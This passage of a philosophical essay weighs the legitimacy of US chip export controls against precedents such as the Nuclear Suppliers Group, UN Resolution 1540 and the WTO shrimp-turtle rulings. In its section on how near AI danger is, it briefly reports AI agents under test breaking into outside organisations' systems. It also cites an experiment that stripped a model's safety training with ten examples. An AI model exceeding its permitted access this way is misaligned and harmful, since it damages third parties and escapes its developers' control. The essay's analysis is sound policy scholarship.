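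The full-scope condition also passes Raz's test, but Indonesia has reason to comply even without his theory. Like other NPT members without nuclear weapons, it had already agreed to safeguards, and the treaty's members endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply in 1995.

The group's restrictions on enrichment technology are harder to judge. The same machines make reactor fuel and bomb material, so every country has a reason to want few of them. Some suppliers also sell enriched uranium and gain from having fewer competitors. In 2011 the group decided that its participants should not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT or in breach of it, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011) records. The group meets in private, so outsiders can't easily tell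 how much commercial interests influenced the restrictions. Raz thought that subjects must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they could not reliably benefit from obeying it. On his theory, the group's secrecy therefore weakens its claim to legitimacy. A guaranteed supply of fuel might make the restrictions easier to accept, whatever the suppliers' motives.

The argument is weakest for Pakistan, which never joined the NPT and has nuclear weapons. It would have to give them up to accept full-scope safeguards. Pakistanis might be safer if neither Pakistan nor India had nuclear weapons, but the group cannot offer India's disarmament in return for Pakistan's. The group is not obviously better than Pakistan at judging what Pakistan should do while India stays armed.

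### The 2008 exemption for India

India has never joined the NPT either, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Yet in September 2008 the group agreed to let its participants sell nuclear goods to India's civilian programme without full-scope safeguards. The United States had proposed the change (*NSG Public Statement*, 2008). Daryl Kimball (2008) of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and campaign group, called it "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, welcomed the end of a "technology denial regime" (*Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2008).

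The group did get commitments from India in return, listed in its *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008). India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, put the civilian plants under safeguards, continue its halt on nuclear tests, keep enrichment technology from countries that lacked it, and follow the group's guidelines for its own exports. Someone in Indonesia could reasonably prefer this to an isolated India with no such commitments. The exemption is also limited to goods for safeguarded civilian plants.

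If those undertakings were the reason for the exemption, however, the group should have offered it to any country that gave them, not only to India. The first section of the text also mentions India's energy needs, a reason many countries could give, and the sellers stood to gain a large market. Pakistan has long complained of special treatment for India. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, accused the United States of "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed the deal. A campaign group's accusation is not proof, but governments may join a consensus unwillingly.

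Under the 2008 text, the group's chair is to consult India about changes to the guidelines, even though India has not joined the group. Indonesia, which had accepted full-scope safeguards, has no comparable promise.

The 2011 restriction on enrichment makes it harder to say that the group simply does what suits its friends. The Hindu reports that India's foreign minister told parliament that the 2008 exemption involved "reciprocal commitments" and that India's partners must honour them. The exemption's text supports him less than he claimed, because it left the most sensitive exports subject to the group's special restrictions. But when India agreed to the deal, suppliers were only urged to be careful with those exports.

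The exemption damaged the group's claim to be impartial about who deserves to buy much more than its claim that its experts know which equipment matters. On a piecemeal view of authority, Indonesia can still treat the control lists as binding while denying that the group judges exceptions fairly.

### How chips differ from nuclear goods

The hardest steps of the chip supply chain have far fewer manufacturers than nuclear dual-use goods do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, compared with one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. Nuclear suppliers needed a group because a determined buyer could otherwise turn to another supplier, whereas the United States can often act alone.

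That makes chip controls easier to enforce, but it also removes a check on the United States. In London, the United States had to persuade the Soviet Union and France, and each supplier could block a rule that merely favoured another. BIS negotiates with allies when it wants them to pass their own laws, but it can issue a rule without anyone's agreement.

AI chips also have much wider civilian use than nuclear items. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and reactor fuel differs physically from bomb material, but the same AI chip can be used to forecast the weather, read medical scans or train a model that helps with cyberattacks. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group considers a dual-use item, it weighs how much non-nuclear use the item has, and by that criterion AI chips would be awkward to list. Mistakenly refusing a nuclear export may delay one power station,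 whereas mistaken chip controls can affect almost every part of an economy. The independence condition therefore matters more for chips, because telling a country how much AI compute it may have comes close to telling it how to develop.

### Expertise, coordination and impartiality in chip oversight

BIS knows a great deal about which chips are powerful and how smugglers move them, but this does not mean it knows which uses of AI are dangerous. Its remote-access rule covers a Chinese weather service that rents 800 H100 chips in Frankfurt, but not a German start-up that uses the same chips to train a model for finding software flaws, provided the start-up has no Chinese owner or client. A government might do better to follow the national AI safety institutes that Belfield describes when judging the danger of AI systems, since they test models directly. Several countries, including Singapore,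 Japan and South Korea, already have such an institute and so have less reason to defer to Washington.

Expertise about chips also becomes less useful if dangerous work needs few of them. Belfield assumes that the most capable systems will go on needing enormous computing power, and admits that his proposals would be much less compelling otherwise. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. He argues that restrictions can push users towards suppliers whom nobody monitors. His evidence on smuggling and on employees' use of banned AI tools shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions made AI more dangerous overall.

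The need for coordination is a better argument for some kind of chip oversight. If one careless developer could harm people everywhere, each country has a reason to accept limits as long as the others do. A country that restrained itself alone would lose business and gain little safety. Control over chips could hold every country to a common rule. Belfield proposes that countries be allowed to import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of AI. The present American rules do not hold every country to a common rule, because they put no such limits on American developers.

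The rules are weakest on impartiality, because some of their aims, such as keeping China's computing power below America's, rest on America's own reasons. A Japanese citizen who fears China's army may share some of those reasons, and BIS could have authority over her country on that matter. A hospital in Chengdu has reasons to avoid an AI disaster but none to preserve American superiority, so a directive meant to preserve that superiority fails the dependence thesis.

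A defender can reply that a biased authority may still be worth obeying if one's own judgement is bad enough.

### A country with no evaluators

Suppose a country's government fears AI accidents, has nobody who can test a model, and wants to build an industry of its own. Over several years, the country's companies propose 100 large training projects, 10 of them dangerous. The government could leave decisions about these projects to its own ministry, an independent international body of evaluators, or an agency of the supplier state. The numbers in this example are invented.

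| Who decides | Dangerous projects stopped (of 10) | Harmless projects stopped (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| The country's own ministry | 4 | 20 |
| Independent evaluators | 8 | 9 |
| The supplier state's agency | 8 | 40 |

The independent evaluators do better on both counts, so on Raz's test they have authority over these decisions. The example also shows why Raz thought directives must pre-empt the judgment of those they bind. If the ministry overruled the evaluators whenever it disagreed with them, it would stop only 4 dangerous projects, as it would on its own.

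The supplier's agency recognises danger equally well, but it also stops many harmless projects that would compete with its own companies. Whether the country does better by obeying depends on how much harm an accident would do. The defender is right that if one dangerous project could kill thousands of people, stopping four more dangerous projects may be worth losing 20 harmless ones. But Raz's test compares obedience only with the country's own judgement, which is poor. Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of comparative benefit is more demanding here, because the agency would also fail it if a feasible alternative would do much better.

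The country could try to obey the agency on danger and ignore it on everything else, but this works only if the agency explains its decisions. If the agency refuses without giving a reason, the country can't tell whether the officials saw a dangerous model or a rival company. If the agency published its safety findings separately, the country could treat those as binding and contest the rest.

Even if the agency were unbiased, the independence condition would probably leave the country to decide much of how much risk to accept for new jobs, since that depends partly on what kind of society its people want. It wouldn't leave the country free to impose a serious risk on its neighbours. The agency's authority should also shrink over time, because once the country has trained its own evaluators, it may be in the position of Raz's pharmacologist. A supplier that withheld the compute needed to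 train those evaluators would be prolonging the ignorance its authority depended on.

### Whether better judgement gives a right to command

Several philosophers think that the theory fails to distinguish good advice from a right to command. Stephen Darwall, in *Authority and Reasons* (2010), gives the example of a financial expert. Someone might save more for retirement by following the expert's instructions exactly, and would be foolish not to. But the expert could not demand obedience, or hold the saver to account for spending the money on a holiday. Scott Hershovitz argues in *The Role of Authority* (2011) that a right to command comes from a person's role in a practice, such as being a parent, and that good advice does not create such a role. If they are right, showing that BIS judges well would show only that foreigners should listen to it.

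Daniel Viehoff objects on grounds of equality. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), he argues that democratic decisions have authority because people who obey them can avoid ruling one another through unequal power. The supplier states hold their position because their companies make things that others need, not because their judgement proved better.

A follower of Raz can say that the independence condition handles the case of the saver, since how people spend their own money is largely their own business. Raz also held that political authorities need actual power, because without it they could not coordinate anyone. This explains why a professor has no authority over world chip sales, however good her judgement. The power requirement is less convincing as an answer to Viehoff, who objects to letting unequal power settle who rules.

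A better reply begins with duties that people already have. The saver owes nobody a larger pension, but a country owes its neighbours protection from serious accidents on its territory. The neighbours can demand that protection and complain if the country fails to provide it, and a body that works out what the duty requires could make the demand on their behalf. Members of the NPT have a claim of this kind on one another, which gives the Nuclear Suppliers Group some standing to insist on safeguards. No comparable treaty covers AI, but a country has a duty not to endanger others even without one. BIS could perhaps invoke that duty against a data centre hosting something very dangerous, but not to protect an American lead, because no foreign country owes the United States such a lead.

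## Security Council Resolution 1540: rules for all made by a few in an emergency

A grave and imminent danger might entitle a few states to make rules for everyone, even if nobody has authorized them to do so. The UN Security Council acted on this idea in April 2004, when its fifteen members ordered all 191 UN member states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. Some supporters of controls on AI compute reason similarly. They think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that a treaty would come too late to prevent it.

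### What the Council ordered

The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly bind governments, but by 2004 many governments were also worried about private groups. A Japanese cult had released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, someone had posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, and Pakistan had recently uncovered a nuclear smuggling network that involved its own nationals. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for a resolution.

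The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires every state to pass laws barring anyone not acting for a government from making, buying or moving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard sensitive materials, control exports and re-exports, check end users, and punish violations. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses many of the same tools for chips. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace, to make clear that these duties were binding. Even states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as India, Pakistan and Israel, had to meet the same requirements.

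The resolution leaves each state to work out the details of its own laws and does not alter anyone's rights under the existing treaties. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) points out that the Council could act faster by resolution than through a treaty, and that the resolution does not authorise the use of force.

### Six days before the vote

The Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) negotiated the draft among themselves for about five months, according to Pakistan, which held one of the temporary seats. Datan's *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005) describes how the draft narrowed into a code of conduct that the five could agree on. Six other governments, including South Africa's and New Zealand's, then asked for a public debate. The UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation of weapons of mass destruction*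 (2004) is the official record of that debate. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, and the chair gave each four minutes.

Supporters of the draft stressed speed. Britain's representative argued that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority. Singapore's representative agreed that a treaty would be ideal but thought it could take years. He added that a single attack might destroy a country as small as his.

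Almost everyone shared the aim, but several governments objected to the method. Pakistan's representative asked whether the Council had the right to tell states what laws to pass. He thought the danger was real but not imminent, and that five countries with vetoes and nuclear weapons were badly suited to supervise everyone else. India's representative complained that the Council would both write the rules and check compliance, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" The United Nations' *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent* reports that South Africa's representative called it "unjust and unsustainable" for the Council to assume sweeping power to legislate for the world. He also worried about the burden on hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, which use some of the materials the resolution would control.

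Algeria's representative thought the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but he supported the resolution as an exception and wanted governments to begin negotiating a treaty at the same time. New Zealand similarly called the resolution a "stopgap".

The Philippines produced no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and so had none to spread, but the resolution would give it the same duties as countries that produced them. "Those who are bound should be heard," its representative told the Council. This is a modest version of the all-subjected principle, because the representative asked for a hearing, not a vote.

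The consultations changed some of the text. The sponsors had already added a reference to disarmament and, at China's request, removed one to interdiction (stopping suspect shipments in transit). After the debate the Council gave its monitoring committee two years instead of the six months in the draft, as several speakers had asked. But it did not accept a proposal from Brazil and Algeria to apply Chapter VII only to the first three paragraphs. The outsiders influenced the details but did not decide whether the Council should legislate at all. The members adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004). Pakistan voted for it, and its representative thanked the sponsors for trying to meet his country's concerns.

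Seven months passed between Bush's request and the vote. If five governments had time to bargain in private despite the danger, they also had time to hear the others, and one day of debate added very little delay. The same is true of chip controls. BIS spent about a year preparing the Diffusion Rule, so it can hardly claim it had no time to ask Malaysia or Poland for their views before the rule took effect.

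The Council also had a better claim to be obeyed than BIS has. The General Assembly elects ten of the Council's fifteen members, and every UN member had promised in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Pakistan and Algeria could reasonably doubt that this promise covered general legislation, but Malaysia has never promised to carry out BIS's decisions.

### A temporary committee

The resolution's duties on states never had an expiry date, but the Council set up the monitoring committee "for a period of no longer than two years". In April 2006 it extended the mandate by two years, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. It added three years in 2008 and ten in 2011. After two short extensions, it voted in 2022 to keep the committee until November 2032.

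The expiry dates forced the Council to vote again, but the same body that had declared the emergency made each decision to continue. In 2005, after years of talks, the General Assembly adopted a treaty against nuclear terrorism that covers some of the same matters, but no treaty has replaced the whole resolution. The danger of terrorism remains, so the renewals may well have been sensible. But the argument that a treaty would take too long is weaker after twenty years. A rule that old needs another justification, such as the agreement of the states that have had to follow it.

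### The argument applied to AI compute

An emergency argument for control of AI compute by the supplier states might run as follows:

1. AI systems that need very large amounts of compute to train could cause a catastrophe.
2. Waiting for a treaty would make the catastrophe much harder to prevent.
3. Only the supplier states can act in time.
4. Therefore the supplier states may control compute everywhere, without giving the people they bind a share in the decision.

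The conclusion follows from the premises only with the added principle that a party who alone can prevent a catastrophe may make rules for others in order to prevent it.

A rescue example suggests that this principle is partly right. A stranger who breaks down a door to save a child from a fire does nothing wrong, and the neighbours should not stop him. But he doesn't gain the right to run the household, and he should leave once the fire is out. Similarly, an emergency might give foreigners a reason not to obstruct a temporary ban on certain chip sales, but it would not give BIS general authority over their data centres.

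### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument for the first premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could make nuclear weapons from glass, metal and a battery, so that one angry person working in a kitchen could destroy a city. Nuclear weapons turned out to be difficult to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

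The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world can't reliably solve global problems that require cooperation. People's motives also vary enough that somebody would use a very destructive technology if they could.

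Bostrom's argument supports the claim that a catastrophe is possible, which is all that the first premise needs. He does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, and he does not show that AI is a black ball. If he is right, the world also has a reason to build much stronger policing and global governance, but many states could control that governance together instead of leaving it to an office in Washington.

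### How near the danger is

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the danger is near. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028.

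The break-ins show that developers sometimes lose control of their agents, but not that the agents could devastate a civilisation. Company heads know more than most people about what their systems can do, but they also have commercial interests, and a general slowdown might protect the leading companies from their rivals. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey, reports a much later date than 2028. The experts' median estimate for when AI will outperform skilled professionals at almost all mainly non-physical work is 2050, assuming this happens this century. The institute has also warned that such experts may be underestimating recent progress. The danger could also come before that milestone, since a less capable system might help someone make a biological weapon.

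A government can therefore reasonably believe that the danger from AI is close, but it can't expect every other government to agree. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, describes AI as a fast-moving challenge on which there is no consensus. In 2004, even the critics of Resolution 1540 agreed that terrorists should not have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and that the law had gaps. They accepted the Council's reason for acting even though they disputed its right to act. Supplier states that declared an AI emergency would be imposing their view of the danger as well as their rules.

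### Why acting early might matter

Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears human extinction from AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. His main reason is that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while the finished model can run on a few. If governments wait until a dangerous model exists, they will have to watch far smaller machines, and they can't verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

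Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a fixed amount of compute, and a dangerous model currently needs ten times that amount. The model would come under the limit in about two years at the slow end of the range, and in less than seven months at the fast end.

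Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and concludes that governments should act early. Uncertainty is a fair reason to prepare, but governments can't use it to determine when an emergency has begun. Someone could have made the same argument in 2016 and could make it again in 2040, whatever happens in between. It supports modest measures that keep options open, such as recording where chips are, much better than it supports an immediate ban.

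The proposals are demanding. Barnett describes a regime that would ban training above a compute threshold, gather all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and have states inspect one another. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button". Developers would need licences to use large amounts of compute, chips would have built-in limits on how much training they could do, and a global registry would track who owned them. Export controls and production quotas would limit the supply of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware does not yet exist in a usable form and that governments have not agreed to any of this.

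### Whether only supplier states can act in time

The case for relying on supplier states is that nobody else seems ready. Chesterman thinks that major changes in global institutions require a crisis, as when the Second World War led to the United Nations. He cites a UN estimate that only seven countries belonged to all seven main international AI initiatives, while about a hundred belonged to none. Governments discussing AI at a UN summit in 2024 had little interest in anything ambitious and very little money. The supplier states, by contrast, already control a supply chain with very few factories.

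But stopping chip deliveries would not by itself prevent a catastrophe. Barnett insists that restraint must be global and verifiable by rivals, since any country could produce a dangerous system and no state will hold back for long while its rivals press on. He thinks a workable regime could grow out of an agreement between the United States and China. The supplier states can therefore keep restraint possible on their own, but they need China to put it into practice. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that export controls make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Their report is not neutral on that question, but if it is even partly right, controls that gain time could also make the eventual agreement harder to reach.

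The United States can also do a great deal without governing foreigners. According to Barnett, most AI chips are in American data centres, and many of the most capable models come from American companies. Congress could limit what those companies train, and American voters could hold it to account. An American limit alone might only let Chinese developers catch up, so it might need supporting controls abroad. The third premise could justify such controls, but it does much less to justify a government controlling foreigners while leaving its own developers free.

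### Limits on emergency power

States have long tried to stop rulers from abusing emergencies. In the Roman Republic, a consul had to appoint the dictator, who could serve no more than six months. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a government may suspend some rights in a publicly declared emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must tell the other parties to the treaty what it has suspended and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends. These practices suggest four limits that an emergency power over compute should also respect.

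The power must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would be enough. BIS would have to show why restraining American developers, voluntary reporting or an agreement with the host government would not work. Resolution 1540 passes this test more easily than most chip rules do, because a terrorist can buy materials wherever the law is weakest, and a single state without controls can therefore endanger all the others.

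The burden a power imposes must be proportionate to the danger it removes, and that burden can grow after the power begins. Barnett expects that a pause lasting more than a few months would require limits on research, and that governments might have to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. People who would accept a ban on giant training runs might not accept these measures.

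The power should have a time limit, after which it lapses unless someone renews it for good reasons. American export law has a poor record on time limits. Congress let its main export-control statute expire in August 2001, and President Bush declared a national emergency to keep the controls going. Presidents renewed the emergency every year for 17 years, longer than a real emergency usually lasts, until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

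Someone independent of the body that declares an emergency should have a say in whether it exists and when it has ended. Resolution 1540 fails this test, as India implied when it asked about monitors. But the Council's fifteen governments have different interests, which makes them a better check than one government. Under the chip rules, the US government decides how serious the danger is, what to do about it and when to stop.

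### Accountability before and after

Buchanan and Keohane tried to solve the problem of the independent judge for a harder case, in which states use military force to prevent a future attack. They published *The Preventive Use of Force* in 2004, a year after the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. They reject a complete ban on preventive force because many people could sometimes die if states waited, but they don't trust states to judge their own cases.

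Under their proposal, before a state acts, it must present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to a later review. Afterward, an impartial commission examines whether the danger was real and whether the state acted as it had promised. If the commission finds the action unjustified, those who took it pay a penalty, for instance by compensating the victims. If it finds the action justified, the governments that opposed it must share the costs. This gives each side a reason to be honest at the start. If the Council fails to approve a justified action, a coalition of democratic states could consider it under similar rules.

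One could adapt this to chips. Before restricting sales to Malaysia in the name of preventing a catastrophe, the supplier states would present their evidence to a panel that included recipient states. They would specify the danger, state the amount of compute that creates it, and set a date for review. If the panel later found that they had exaggerated the danger, they would have to compensate the operators who had lost business, perhaps with a guaranteed supply of chips.

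The second stage is harder for AI than for weapons. Inspectors could search Iraq after the invasion, but if BIS prevents a training run, there is no model to inspect, and officials can always claim they averted the disaster. A commission could still compare their prediction with what happened elsewhere. If companies in other countries trained many models with the same amount of compute and none proved dangerous, the prediction would look poor. The commission could also judge whether the officials had believed their own evidence, partly by checking whether they applied the same limit at home.

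Chip controls don't kill anyone directly, so a supplier state should perhaps face lighter requirements than a state that wants to start a war. The review could come after the first restrictions if the danger were urgent. But the lower stakes are also a reason to expect consultation, because a short delay in a chip rule rarely does as much harm as a delay in stopping an attack.

### Which chip rules the argument covers

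BIS's stated aims of national security and foreign policy cover much more than preventing catastrophe. Keeping advanced chips out of a rival's missile programme may be a good aim, but it isn't about preventing a disaster for everyone. Anyone who defends a particular rule as a way to prevent catastrophe therefore has to show that it would help to do so.

Controls on chipmaking machines fit best. Barnett regards the small number of chip factories as an asset, since inspectors could monitor them if governments later agreed on a limit. Rules that help governments find and count chips also fit, including anti-smuggling measures and some of the remote-access rule's reporting duties. These measures would help an international regime as well as the United States. They also preserve the suppliers' dominance, so a supplier state has a reason to recommend them even if it doesn't fear a catastrophe.

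The limit on renting to Chinese companies fits less well. It applies from the equivalent of about 760 H100 chips, roughly a thirteenth of the low end of Barnett's range for training a leading model. A low limit could still be useful if developers learned to train one model across many small clusters. But, as the Frankfurt data centre example showed, the limit depends on the customer's ties to China rather than on how dangerous its model is.

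The January 2026 policy that allowed reviews of H200 sales to China is the hardest to explain by fear of catastrophe. An official who thought a Chinese training run might end civilisation would be unlikely to approve the sales in return for a 25 per cent cut. The policy makes more sense as an attempt to earn money and keep China dependent on American technology while limiting its progress.

Slowing China could make everyone safer if it gives American developers a comfortable lead, because they would then have time to slow down and check their systems. In a close race, they may skip those checks. This argument is plausible, but only if developers use their lead for caution, and they may instead use it to get further ahead. If Washington tied its controls abroad to enforceable limits at home, the safety argument would cover much more of what BIS does.

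### How small changes in the odds reverse the verdict

Even someone who accepts all the premises must weigh the danger against the risk that the supplier states will misuse their power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm to the world, serious misuse of control over compute would cause 50, and restricting chips would certainly cause 3 through lost development. The net benefit of this control is 1,000 times the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, minus 50 times the probability of misuse, minus 3.

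| Assumption | Fall in risk of catastrophe | Probability of misuse | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.0% | 10% | 10 − 5 − 3 = +2 |
| Controls work half as well | 0.5% | 10% | 5 − 5 − 3 = −3 |
| Misuse is more likely | 1.0% | 15% | 10 − 7.5 − 3 = −0.5 |
| Review and time limits | 0.9% | 4% | 9 − 2 − 3 = +4 |

In the starting case, the power is worth having only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.8 percentage points. Nobody can estimate the effect of chip controls that precisely. Two honest officials could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and a supplier state could reach the conclusion it preferred by slightly adjusting an estimate.

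In the last row, the limits make the controls a little less effective because reviews take time, but they also make misuse much less likely, so the net benefit doubles. Someone who cares only about results can therefore have good reason to accept limits on the power. However, the limits would do more harm than good if a review delayed action long enough to lose most of the protection.

Some people would object that human extinction is far worse than 1,000 units. If it counted as a million, even a tiny reduction in risk would outweigh the other harms in the table, but so high a number would also justify almost any power for almost any government that claimed to be reducing the risk, including China's power over rare earths. Misuse might also be much worse than 50 units if control over compute let one state or company dominate the world permanently. Raising either estimate without reconsidering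 the other would decide the question in advance.

The table also adds up harms across the whole world without showing who would suffer them. Everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but countries such as Malaysia would bear most of the lost development and perhaps much of the misuse, while the supplier states would hold the power and set the numbers.

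## The shrimp and turtle dispute: fair procedure for foreign states

A country that can't vote on a chip rule can still ask to see the case against it, answer that case, and have someone outside the agency review the decision. In 1998 a World Trade Organization (WTO) tribunal found that the United States had denied foreign governments all three when it restricted shrimp imports. The US government then changed its procedure but kept the restriction.

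### The ban on shrimp

Sea turtles often drown in the nets of shrimp trawlers. A turtle excluder device is a grid in the net with an opening that lets turtles escape. In 1987 the United States began requiring its own trawlers to use the device, or shorten their tows, in areas where many turtles were dying. Two years later Congress banned imports of shrimp caught by methods that harm turtles, unless the State Department certified the exporting country. The same law required the secretary of state to seek agreements with other governments on protecting turtles.

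At first the State Department applied the ban only to 14 countries in and around the Caribbean, and gave them three years to adapt. An American environmental group, Earth Island Institute, sued. In December 1995 a US trade court ordered the department to extend the ban to the whole world by 1 May 1996, which gave the remaining countries four months. India, which estimated that its fleet used about 47,000 mechanised nets, complained to the WTO together with Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand.

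Srivastava and Ahuja (2002), in *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence*, found that the ban had a negligible economic effect on India and that the devices were cheap. They thought the case mattered far more for the trading system.

WTO rules generally forbid import bans but allow exceptions, including one for conserving exhaustible natural resources. A government that uses these exceptions may not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in the same conditions. A first panel of judges rejected the American ban as a threat to the trading system, and the United States appealed.

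### The 1998 ruling

In *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (1998), the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, accepted the aim of the ban and held that the conservation exception covered this type of measure. But it found that American officials had applied the ban unfairly.

American officials certified a country's trawlers only if its government adopted essentially the same programme as the United States, whatever the conditions in its waters. They refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the trawlers had used suitable devices. The judges inferred that the officials cared more about getting other governments to copy American law than about the turtles.

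The United States had also negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. It concluded a turtle treaty with Latin American governments in 1996, but it proposed nothing to the four Asian governments until the ban already applied to them, and then the two sides seem only to have exchanged documents. It also gave the Caribbean countries more time and more help to adopt the new nets.

The judges also faulted the certification process, calling it "singularly informal and casual". A country that applied had no formal opportunity to speak or to answer the arguments against it. Officials gave no written reasons and didn't notify countries that had failed, which could find out only from their absence from a published list. Those countries could not appeal.

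According to the WTO's guide, *Understanding the WTO*, the United States lost because it discriminated between WTO members, not because it tried to protect the environment.

### The 2001 ruling

Congress did not change the law, and the ban stayed in force. In July 1999 the State Department issued new guidelines that let a country qualify with any programme that protected turtles comparably well, even without the American device. Officials who expected to refuse an application now had to tell the applicant government why, suggest what it could do to qualify, and consider its reply. American diplomats also joined talks on turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia, which led to a memorandum of understanding in 2001.

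Malaysia went back to the WTO and argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before imposing a ban, since otherwise any government could offer to negotiate on its own terms and then do as it liked. The Appellate Body answered in *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp and Shrimp Products* (2001) that such a requirement would give every country in the talks a veto over whether the United States could comply with WTO law. It required comparable efforts to negotiate with each group of countries, but not a comparable outcome.

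Malaysia also objected that the standards were still American. The judges replied that exceptions of this kind often let an importing country set conditions by itself. They accepted the new guidelines because these let other governments reach the same level of protection in their own way. That acceptance held only as long as the United States kept making serious efforts to reach an agreement. The judges could not say how officials would have treated Malaysia, because it had never applied for certification.

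### A unilateral rule with an outside judge

Congress wrote the shrimp rule and the State Department administered it, without giving foreign governments a vote. The tribunal still accepted the rule once officials explained their decisions, listened to replies and allowed for local conditions. A country can therefore make its own rule much more acceptable abroad without making it multilateral. This matters for chip controls because BIS is unlikely to give Malaysia or Poland a vote on them.

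The tribunal decided only that the ban was lawful under a treaty, which doesn't settle whether the United States had a moral right to impose it. But most of the faults it found matter outside trade law too, because it's hard to respect a decision when officials give no reasons for it and never ask for the affected country's side.

The judges who reviewed this unilateral rule were also part of a multilateral system. All five governments had joined the WTO and accepted its tribunals, so the judges' authority rested partly on the complainants' consent. Even so, when members met to adopt the first ruling, a range of countries accused the Appellate Body of acting on political rather than legal considerations, as Raghavan (1998) reports in *WTO Appellate Body assailed for usurping jurisdiction*.

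Shrimp exporters also had more options than chip buyers do, because they could comply by using a cheap device or sell to someone else. A company that cannot get a licence for advanced chips may have no comparable supplier, so it needs a fair hearing more than an Indian trawler owner did.

### Global administrative law

Within one country, administrative law lets people challenge officials without having to win an election first. A factory owner who loses a permit can usually demand reasons and go to court. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, argue that similar standards are growing up for regulation across borders. They define global administrative law as the mechanisms, principles and practices that make global regulators more accountable. They draw its standards from scattered practice:

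- **Participation.** Those whom a decision affects can present their views and information before the regulator decides.
- **Transparency.** They can find out what the rules are and how the regulator applies them.
- **Reasons.** The regulator explains its decision and answers the main arguments against it.
- **Review.** A court or another independent body can examine the decision.
- **Substantive limits.** The measure is proportionate, has a rational connection to its aim, restricts no more than it needs to, and respects expectations that the regulator itself created.

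One of their examples is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group that combats money laundering. It keeps a list of uncooperative countries and lets a country's government comment before listing the country. A country facing listing is in a position close to that of one BIS considers risky. Another example, the World Bank's Inspection Panel, hears complaints from people affected by the bank's projects but can only recommend changes.

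This law probably does not yet bind BIS. Kingsbury and colleagues treat a national agency as part of global administration when it regulates conduct mainly abroad, as BIS does, but they also call the field embryonic. The State Department had to give Malaysia a fair process over shrimp because a treaty required it, and no treaty clearly does the same for chips. For BIS, the standards are therefore better understood as a test of fairness than as existing legal duties.

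The test is useful because it requires much less than global democracy. Meeting it can satisfy people who claim only a right to be heard, though perhaps not the companies and governments that a rule binds.

### How BIS measures up

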